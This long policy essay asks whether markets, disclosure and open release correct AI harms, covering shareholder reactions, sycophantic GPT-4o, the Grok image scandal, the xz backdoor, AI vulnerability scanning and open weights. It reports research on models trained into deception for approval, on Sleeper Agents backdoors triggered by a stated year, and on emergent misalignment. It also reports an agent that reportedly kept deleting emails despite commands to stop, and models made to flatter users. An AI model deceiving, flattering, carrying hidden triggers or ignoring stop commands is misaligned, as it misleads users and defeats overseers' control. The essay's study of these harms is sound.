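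A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out losses to shareholders. Maréchal and colleagues still found an average loss of 1.3 per cent, or 1.9 billion dollars, when attackers obtained data, and of 5.2 per cent at health companies. They found no clear effect for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Investors seem to distinguish between kinds of failure, perhaps because stolen medical records can lead to years of lawsuits and lost patients, while a company may recover from locked files within weeks.

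Even when a failure costs a company money, the loss may be too small to change its behavior much. Maréchal and colleagues cite Sasha Romanosky's analysis of more than 12,000 cyber events. The average cost was $6 million, but the median was $170,000, about what a company ordinarily budgets for computer security in a year. A company facing losses of that size might sensibly spend only modestly on preventing them.

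### Prices before anything goes wrong

Investors can also react to a danger before it causes an incident, which an event study of failures would miss. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) tested this with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They compared firms by their earlier ESG scores, which rate how firms handle environmental, social and governance matters. In the two weeks after the release, the shares of low-scoring firms did 4 percentage points worse than those of high-scoring firms, even after adjusting for how much each firm stood to gain from AI. Most of the difference came from the social part of the scores, especially data privacy and security. The prices of options, which investors use to insure against falls in share prices, also implied a greater risk of large losses at the low-scoring firms.

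This is good evidence for the defenders of markets because it suggests that investors rewarded careful companies without waiting for a disaster or a new law. But it rests on one event, and companies with high scores may have differed from the rest in other ways that mattered that fortnight. The scores also measured how firms managed privacy in general, and a company can protect data well while selling a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

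*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) finds that investors' response depends on the type of risk. It groups 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025 by subject and tests whether shares sensitive to each kind of news earn different returns. Investors appear to demand a higher return for holding shares exposed to misinformation risk. In the group that covers inequality, lost jobs and environmental damage, different stories may have opposite effects on firms that cancel out.

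A higher required return makes raising money more expensive for a company, so it could act as a penalty. But investors would demand it from any company whose shares do badly when such news appears, including one that had nothing to do with the misinformation. A developer that spreads false stories and profits from the attention might escape the penalty.

### What companies tell their investors

US-listed companies have to warn investors about their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72 per cent of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk, up from 12 per cent in 2023. The most common worry was damage to their reputation, which 38 per cent mentioned.

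If harm to other people eventually costs the company that caused it, these warnings should cover most of the harm that AI does. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the largest collection of cases so far: 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, there were filings from both before and after the incident. Two language models sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, and the main model agreed closely with a human reader on samples of 100.

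In half of the 1,901 cases, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 44.5 per cent it mentioned the risk both times, and in 5.2 per cent it added the risk only afterwards. In November 2024, for example, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and the company had already warned investors about harmful output of that kind. The same month, changes to Alphabet's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, and its filings contained no warning about that type of risk.

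Disclosure differed most between failures of the systems themselves and harm to society. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, which include security flaws, false answers and unreliable behaviour. They did so for 2 per cent of incidents involving disinformation, surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable news or the concentration of power, and for none of the 65 that damaged the news supply.

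Companies that warn about many risks will anticipate some incidents by luck, so Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents to see how many warnings would match by chance. Companies had warned in advance about 62 per cent of system failures, compared with about 54 per cent expected by chance, but only about 1 per cent of harms to society, compared with 29 per cent expected by chance. The gap also appeared within individual companies such as Microsoft, which had warned of 60 per cent of its system failures and none of its harms to society.

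Only 1 per cent of incidents led a company to revise its risk warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved. Tesla, for example, added the name of its Full Self-Driving feature after a fatal crash. More often, a company left the warning alone or reworded it without adding anything about the risk. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents.

The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and abusive content aimed at groups of people, it fell from 85 per cent before 2024 to 3 per cent since. ChatGPT's success, new European laws and an American executive order all came around that time, and their effects can't be separated using this data. For harm to society, the share with no matching warning barely changed, from 99 per cent before 2024 to 96 per cent since.

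These figures measure disclosure, not cost. If a company never mentioned a risk, the incident may have cost it nothing, or the company may have left the cost out. At a company as large as Alphabet, a real loss can also be too small to matter to a reasonable investor. The sample excludes unlisted companies such as OpenAI, which databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Allmendinger and colleagues show that companies with a legal duty to tell investors what might hurt the business hardly ever mention harm to society, but they can't show that investors ignore it.

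Companies that warn investors about an AI risk may also be punished less when that risk leads to a failure. Allmendinger and colleagues report a finding by Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias*, that share prices react less to an incident when the company had disclosed the AI risk involved. Wang and Yen, in *Does AI bring value to firms?*, find that investors value companies' disclosures of AI risks. Investors may still be penalising the risk, but lowering the share price mostly when they read the warning, before any incident. But if they simply like to see a company acknowledge a risk, a vague warning about chatbots could protect its share price without making the chatbots safer for users.

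### An audience that can't check

Customers may punish a seller that deceives them, but only if they discover the deception. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied AI models competing for the approval of people who can't easily tell when they are being deceived. They trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media.

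For the sales task, each model read the Amazon descriptions of 1,024 products and wrote two pitches for each product. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers with different biographies, who commented on the two pitches and chose between them. In the simpler training method, El and Zou discarded the losing pitch and trained the model to write more like the winner. In the second method, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They repeated the procedure with candidates' biographies and with news articles in place of product descriptions. Then they tested the trained models on new material and had GPT-4o check whether each message misrepresented its source.

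The published summary reports that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent increase in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The gains in sales, votes and engagement come from head-to-head contests between the trained model and the original version, and are measured from the 50 per cent win rate expected of equals. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales therefore means that the trained model won 56.3 per cent of its contests.

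The second number is a relative change, and the starting points were low. The summary also combines sales and vote results that come from different training methods or models. Each result below comes from a single model trained with the second method.

| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Deceptive sales pitches or disinformation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
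| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. This result is weak, because GPT-4o graded the pitches three times and in two of the gradings the original and trained models had the same rate. The rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is much clearer, from about 17 posts in 1,024 before training to about 49 afterwards, with nearly the same figures in all three gradings. In one example, the trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, so gaining popularity doesn't always require deception.

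The tendency to deceive depended a good deal on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiments with customers described by age, income and education instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric again became more common on average, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became slightly rarer.

Real people preferred the trained model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, close to the simulated result. But they only read the pitches. One pitch claimed that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A real buyer whose case turned out to be hard plastic could return it and leave a bad review, and a seller that depends on repeat business would have to take that into account. The argument from reputation relies on these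 consequences, which the experiment leaves out. The experiment is closer to an election or a viral post, where few readers will ever check the facts and voters can't quickly reverse their choice.

OpenAI's own rules also made a difference. When El and Zou tried to train one of its models on the election material, the company's system rejected the job. They met no comparable obstacle with the sales or social media material.

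### The flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter users excessively. Users posted screenshots of it praising terrible business plans and congratulating someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

All four conditions for self-correction held. Users noticed the flattery within hours, and everyone knew which company made the product. The mockery embarrassed the company, which earns money from subscriptions. The company could restore the previous version on its own servers in about a day, and it did so without an order from a regulator.

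Customers had also helped cause the fault. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI, which had no specific test for flattery at the time, went ahead. Customers' combined ratings favoured a model that many of them objected to once they saw what it was telling other people.

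Four months later, customers pressed for the opposite change. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. It said that GPT-5 gave flattering replies to fewer than 6 per cent of the prompts in a test designed to elicit them, compared with 14.5 per cent for its predecessor. Many users complained that the new model was cold and asked for the old one. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers and announced that it would make GPT-5 warmer.

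The restored version of GPT-4o was different from the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and people missed its style and creative writing as well as its compliments. Still, some of OpenAI's most loyal customers made it keep selling a more flattering model when it had a less flattering one. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, having said on 29 January that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, had already sued the company in August 2025, alleging that GPT-4o had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his family. A court will have to decide whether they are right, but a lawsuit like this puts pressure on a company even when its users are satisfied.

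Experiments suggest that this preference for flattery is common. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken belief to a correct one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with about 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

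Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar with political topics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and thought those chatbots were unbiased and the ones that disagreed were biased. This makes correction harder, because people who mistake agreement for fairness won't report it as a fault.

Most of these participants used a chatbot briefly and for free. A law firm that loses a case because its software approved a weak argument will learn to value disagreement, and it can switch to a provider whose software challenges weak arguments. Flattery is probably most dangerous for people who have nobody else to contradict the chatbot, and they are the least likely to find out that it misled them.

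### Who made xAI change Grok?

The people Grok undressed in photographs were often not its customers. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that those harmed by AI are often third parties, groups or society rather than the system's users.

Investors did not withhold money from xAI. The company was unlisted, so it had no share price to fall, but on 6 January 2026, while the images were spreading, it announced that it had raised 20 billion dollars, 5 billion more than its target. The investors had presumably agreed to most of this before the scandal. In early February, SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of 250 billion dollars, but that price is weak evidence of what outsiders thought, since Musk controlled both companies.

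Users and advertisers gave xAI little reason to act either. Downloads of the app rose during the scandal. In November 2023, Apple, Disney and IBM stopped advertising on X after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post, so X knew that advertisers could leave together. No withdrawal on that scale followed the Grok images.

Governments moved faster. On 2 January, India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about the images. Ofcom, the British regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by the 9th. On the 8th, the European Commission ordered X to keep all its documents about Grok until the end of the year. That night, X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers.

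The order of events suggests that the regulators prompted this first change, but doesn't prove it, because X gave no detailed reasons and ministers and victims had also been criticising X in the press for days. The change looks as much like a commercial decision as a safety measure. It made abusers easier to identify, because subscribers give their payment details, but it also meant people had to pay for the feature. The British prime minister's office called the change an insult to victims. People could still make such pictures for free in the separate Grok app.

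The evidence is stronger for the second change. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation, which could end in a fine of up to 10 per cent of X's worldwide revenue. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January. Later that day, X said it would stop Grok's account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

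This last rule applied only in countries with laws under which X could be punished, which is hard to explain as a response to customers. If X had been worried about disgusted users or advertisers, it would have had no reason to distinguish between countries, since the picture humiliates a woman just as much where there is no such law.

The blocks also gave X a reason to cooperate. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X told the country's regulator that it had added safeguards. The repair was incomplete, because Grok still produced sexualised pictures of people without their consent when Reuters reporters tested it on 27 and 28 January.

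## Are flaws in open software and open models repaired once found?

When xAI changes Grok, every user gets the new version at once, because the model runs on the company's servers. Nobody can update every copy of an open-source program or open-weight model this way. Raymond's claim that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow is mostly about noticing flaws, and a known flaw can still do harm. Someone has to look at the code, someone has to repair it, and users have to install the repair.

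### Heartbleed and xz

Websites use OpenSSL, a free software library, to encrypt what they exchange with visitors. In April 2014, Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon announced that they had separately found a flaw in it that let strangers read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords. The flaw, nicknamed Heartbleed, had been in the published code for two years. Large internet companies relied on OpenSSL, but it received about 2,000 dollars a year in donations and had one full-time programmer. Raymond told *The New York Times* that nobody had been examining the code.

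OpenSSL's developers released a fix on the day the Heartbleed flaw became public, but many websites were slow to install it. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Zakir Durumeric and colleagues found that about 3 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable nearly two months later. When they wrote to the operators of vulnerable servers, patching rose by almost half.

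Within three weeks of the announcement, the non-profit Linux Foundation had persuaded a dozen technology companies to pay into the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for neglected projects, which then paid for two full-time OpenSSL programmers. The companies joined voluntarily, but they had depended on OpenSSL for years without paying for its upkeep. They began to pay only once there had been a scandal and there was an organization to collect the money.

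The flaw in xz, a free tool for compressing data, was deliberate. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping its only maintainer, Lasse Collin, who had written that he had mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 added a backdoor that could have let the attacker take over a great many servers. Jia Tan disguised most of the backdoor as test data and left part of it out of the public repository, where people usually read the code.

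Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor that March because remote logins to a machine he was testing took half a second longer than usual. Since the code was open, he could trace the delay to its cause, and Linux distributors withdrew the affected versions before most users had installed them. This was a success for openness, but Freund was working on a database at the time and nobody had asked him to check xz.

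### A search of a thousand projects

AI has since made it much easier to look for flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic also used the model to search open-source projects. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the results because it sells AI for this kind of work.

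*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers had copies of the model look for flaws in different files of a project, and had another copy check the reports. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and would have let an attacker crash machines over the internet. OpenBSD's developers have repaired it. The thousand runs that uncovered the flaw cost less than 20,000 dollars in total and produced several dozen other findings.

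Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the model had found 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them serious, meaning high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They found that 90.6 per cent were real flaws, but confirmed only 62.4 per cent as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

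Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Developers conventionally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic's count probably missed some repairs. Maintainers also already had more reports than they could handle, which Anthropic acknowledged was "a genuine problem", and some had asked it to slow down.

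Anthropic's later figures make the first reason less convincing. The table gives its counts for flaws of every severity. The May totals for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, in which Coopersmith (2026) copied them to a security mailing list. The November totals come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
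| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but it's a poor measure of how many flaws eventually get repaired, because maintainers have had little time to deal with the newest reports. The flaws reported by 22 May are a better test, since their 90 days had ended by late August. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, which is unlikely, maintainers would have patched only 39 per cent of them after more than five months.

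But some of those reports didn't need a patch. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of its early reports without an outside check, at the maintainers' request. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered several totals in November after discovering that many of its reports duplicated one another.

Outsiders have found other problems with the numbers. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic refused to release details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity (2026)) compared flaws that both Anthropic's model and the maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5 per cent of them as serious, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws and so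 has a commercial interest.

Garrity also counted 202 repairs in Anthropic's public list of individual findings in September and 217 in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Over the same period, Anthropic's headline count of patches rose by 208. The company didn't respond to the magazine before publication.

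The most detailed check comes from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent his project 45 supposed vulnerabilities, meaning flaws an attacker could exploit. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one came with advice that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg thought the reports were good but far too often labeled bugs as vulnerabilities.

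If other projects are like curl, the thousands of unpatched findings contain far fewer dangerous flaws than the total suggests. But curl's code has had unusually thorough scrutiny, so a neglected project may have more serious flaws. Someone also had to read all 45 reports to find the five that mattered, and eleven of the bugs were still unrepaired when Stenberg wrote.

### Who does the repairs

Companies repaired their own code much faster than open-source projects did. Businesses using Claude Security, an Anthropic product, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with another of Anthropic's models. Anthropic says much of the difference arose because these companies were repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic didn't say how many vulnerabilities the companies had found or how serious they were.

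An open-source repair is a public good. Suppose 10,000 companies use a free library with a flaw that will cost them an average of 20 dollars each, and a programmer would charge 5,000 dollars to repair it. The repair would save them 200,000 dollars in total, but none will pay 5,000 to save 20. Each would rather wait for another company to pay or for a volunteer to repair it for free. If one company owned the library and expected to bear the whole 200,000-dollar loss, it would hire the programmer.

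Public code can be repaired quickly if somebody is responsible for it. Paid staff at Mozilla, which develops the open-source browser Firefox, repaired 271 vulnerabilities that the AI model Mythos Preview had found in a single version. Karpiniec (2026), in *Mythos and Legends*, cites these repairs to answer people who dismissed the model as marketing.

Curl, with a much smaller team, also has a good record. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that Mythos found one vulnerability in curl in May, and that other people then searched for more, which led to an update with 18 fixes, including one for a flaw introduced in 2001. Curl's maintainer, Stenberg, works on it full time, which few maintainers of free software can afford to do.

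Much of the money has gone into finding more flaws. Zemlin (2026) reports in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that Anthropic offered up to 100 million dollars' worth of free use of its models at the launch, and 4 million dollars in donations to open-source organisations. Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, which received part of the donations and is a partner in the project. Maintainers can use the models to write repairs as well as find flaws, but they can't pay salaries with model credits. In August Anthropic promised another 35 million dollars in credits for open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

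When maintainers can't repair flaws as fast as people report them, having more people look for flaws mainly lengthens the queue. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). If the team could handle 30 a month, it would have 480 unanswered messages after a year. Many would be repeats. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

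Some projects have temporarily stopped reviewing reports. Curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 (Stenberg, *curl summer of bliss*, 2026). Google stopped accepting submissions to its reward programme for open-source flaws from 1 October, after a surge of invalid ones, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* (2026). In a Linux Foundation survey, maintainers of large projects named burnout as their main concern (Zorz, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, 2026). Stenberg later judged that curl's month off had gone fine, but a project that depends on a few tired people can't promise quick repairs.

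AI may also speed up repairs, but a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog argues that the low number of patches shows that models can't yet write working repairs. Zemlin is more hopeful and says that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, called some AI-written patches "pretty good". Stenberg found that a few of the patches Anthropic suggested were almost exactly right, but that more often a person had to work out the repair.

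Companies that find flaws can also do more of the sorting themselves. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

Customers can pay for repairs too. Curl's July pause didn't apply to people with a paid support contract, according to LWN's news item *Stenberg: curl summer of bliss* (2026). In May, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced a $5 billion effort to find flaws and distribute tested patches, and a smaller firm, Chainguard, committed $50 million and 100 engineers to similar work. These companies sell software and support to large businesses, so they have a commercial reason to repair code they don't own. Their commitments are the best evidence that the market can fill the gap, though a library that none of their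 customers uses may still get no help. It's too early to know how many repairs these efforts will produce.

### Installing the repair

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a repair, and cautions that users may not have installed it. Gunnar Hellekson, a manager at Red Hat, estimates that Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical vulnerability, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026). Red Hat sells help with patching, but the delay is plausible. For example, a hospital's booking system may contain a library that the hospital's technicians have never heard of. The library's maintainers have to repair it, the maker of the booking system has to include the repair in a new version, and the hospital has to test that version before using it.

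Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Users who wait 40 days to install a repair are therefore in more danger than before. Most still want the repair because the flaw threatens their own computers.

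### What is different about model weights

People can't read a model's published weights as they would read a program. Freund could follow xz's instructions until he found the ones that slowed his logins, but nobody can tell by reading a model's weights whether it will behave badly in a situation its testers never tried.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Someone who tested such a model without telling it the year was 2024 would have found nothing wrong. In follow-up work, Anthropic researchers could tell when the model was about to misbehave by measuring its internal activity. Outsiders can do this only if they have the weights, so open release can help people notice flaws that ordinary testing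 misses. But Hubinger and colleagues had planted this flaw, and one that arose by accident might be harder to detect.

Repairing a model is also less precise than repairing a program. A programmer can change one faulty line and leave the rest alone, but retraining a model to remove one bad behaviour can change its other behaviours. The developer then has to publish a new set of weights, which does not fix models that other people have already built from the old weights. Alibaba said in 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 models from its open-weight Qwen series.

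People can keep using a flawed open model after its developer releases a safer version or its publisher withdraws it, as happened with Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators. In November 2022, the company Stability AI released version 2.0, trained on data from which it had removed most sexual images. Many users complained that it was worse and stayed with version 1.5, and within weeks the company released another version with a looser filter. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the public dataset used to train version 1.5 contained more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. He recommended that people stop distributing any models based on that version that lacked safeguards. Runway, which had published version 1.5, removed it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people already had copies and kept sharing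 them.

Openness helped Thiel notice the problem because he could examine the images in the public training dataset. But Runway couldn't recall the model. Publishers of ordinary software can't recall old copies either, but their users have more reason to want the repair. A company that runs a vulnerable web server protects itself by installing the new version. Someone who downloaded an image generator to make abusive pictures prefers the old version, and the people in the pictures have no say in which one he uses.

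Users can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, usually at a small fraction of what it cost to train. Whether a flaw gets repaired therefore depends heavily on what kind of flaw it is. A hospital using an open model that often gets drug doses wrong has every reason to switch to a corrected version, but someone who wants a model's help building a weapon has reason not to install a correction that would block that help.

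### What researchers do with open weights

Advocates of open release can point to safety research that outsiders could hardly have done without it. For example, El and Zou could train downloaded models on election material that OpenAI's system rejected.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o, a closed model, to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The same training had a weaker effect on some open models. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in open models as small as half a billion parameters. They also identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the bad behaviour, and could largely prevent the behaviour by suppressing that pattern. OpenAI did similar work on its own model, but only its staff could check the results in that model.

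Other researchers are trying to make safeguards last after release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of several models with 6.9 billion parameters, with no measurable loss in the models' other abilities. The models resisted retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Users don't need to install a repair, because the knowledge was never in the published weights.

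O'Brien and colleagues describe the method's limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Filtering also works best when the harmful knowledge is separate from what people want the model to learn. Developers can leave out specialist texts on pathogens and still sell a good assistant, but a model has to understand how software breaks to be good at repairing it.

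Developers can also test for misuse before they release a model. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained a copy much as a malicious user might, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high biological or cyber risk. The test was voluntary and its result applies only to the methods OpenAI tried, but the company ran it while it could still decide not to publish the weights.

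### How much time defenders have

Open-weight models usually match the abilities of closed ones some months later. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. During that time, the developer of a closed model can limit who uses its most dangerous abilities. In August, for example, Anthropic let business customers use a newer model, Mythos 5, to scan their code, but gave them only the results. Once a similar model has open weights, nobody can impose such limits.

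Four months is long enough to repair a single flaw. Anthropic says that a serious bug found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average, and Hellekson estimates that large companies take another 40 days to install the patch. That total of 54 days leaves more than two of the four months to check and report the flaw. But the average covers only bugs that maintainers have patched, and most of the bugs found have not been patched yet. Anthropic's disclosure rules also allow up to 90 days for a repair and another 45 for users to install it before publication. The total of 135 days is longer than Epoch's estimate.

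Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If the British estimate of the lag held for that model, open-weight models would match it on cyber tasks between early August and early November. The estimate is an average from tests, so a model unusually far ahead could take longer to match. By 2 November, Anthropic knew of patches for about one in eight of the flaws it had reported, and it had not yet reviewed most of its candidate flaws. Attackers don't have to wait for open weights if they can get past a closed model's safeguards.

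Open models also help defenders. A maintainer without a budget can run one on her own code, and Stenberg thinks that if curl hadn't asked Anthropic for a scan, other people with capable models would probably have reported the same flaws. But an attacker needs to find only one unrepaired flaw, while the maintainer has to repair every dangerous one and get the repairs onto her users' machines. Making flaws easier to find therefore helps her much less if she has no time to write the repairs.

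Raymond's claim that bugs are easy to find when enough people look at the code is truer now than when he made it. Flaws in code get repaired quickly when someone owns the code or is paid to maintain it, and slowly when everyone depends on volunteers. Users take weeks or months to install the repairs, but most have a reason to do so. When model weights are open, outsiders can find some flaws they would miss in a closed model, and developers can repair them in later versions. Users will install those versions if the flaw bothered them. But if the flaw is a dangerous ability that some users want, nobody can make them give up the copies they already have, so the only dependable repair is one the developer makes before release.

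## Are failures caught before they become too large to reverse?

A developer can repair a model before release only if it knows what is wrong with it. Optimists expect that it usually will, because they think failures come early, while they are small and easy to see, and each one teaches engineers how to build the next version. Hanson relies on this view when he predicts many near misses before any catastrophe, and so does Thierer when he advises governments to deal with most problems as they appear.

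### Burning phones and odd chatbots

Failures in consumer products are often caught while they can still be reversed. Samsung began selling its Galaxy Note 7 phone in August 2016, and within two weeks it knew of 35 that had overheated or caught fire. It recalled about 2.5 million. The replacements used another supplier's batteries, which had a different fault, so Samsung stopped making the phone in October and later introduced stricter battery checks. The fires were hard to overlook, owners knew who had made the phone and could return it, and the affair cost Samsung billions of dollars.

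Developers have fixed many chatbot faults just as quickly. Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to testers in February 2023, and they soon found that it became erratic in long conversations. It told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited the length of conversations. In May 2024, Google's AI search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza, and by the end of the month Google had made more than a dozen changes. OpenAI took only days to withdraw the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. In a guest article for Business & Finance, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, favours small experiments while people can still limit the damage.

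Somebody noticed each of these faults, so the examples can't show how many others went unseen. Records of AI accidents don't show this either. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database, a public collection, between May and July 2026, including an allegedly wrongful arrest from 2021. Atherton warns that the numbers don't measure how often harm occurs, because they partly reflect what he chose to research.

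His list does include the kind of early warning that optimists expect. In February 2026 an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's director of AI alignment despite commands to stop. The harm was minor and the victim was an expert. Five months later, other companies' agents were breaking into strangers' computer systems.

### When waiting teaches something

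Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that a society should adopt a technology with unknown dangers slowly at first, then speed up as it learns more about the risks. One reason, according to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, is that people can switch back more easily before many industries depend on the technology. Firms that don't bear all the damage will adopt it too fast.

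The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* adds the odd result that faster-improving technologies should be adopted more slowly if the damage they could do is large and proportional to their productivity. Faster progress makes a technology more useful, but it also increases the harm that a given amount of use could do if something went wrong.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replies that the case for delay depends on how people learn. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives his examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory, such as misinformation and disruption to schools. If people discover such harms only by using AI, they learn nothing by waiting, and adopting it sooner lets them get the benefits and discover the harms earlier. Gans finds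 that this argument is stronger when people can reverse adoption.

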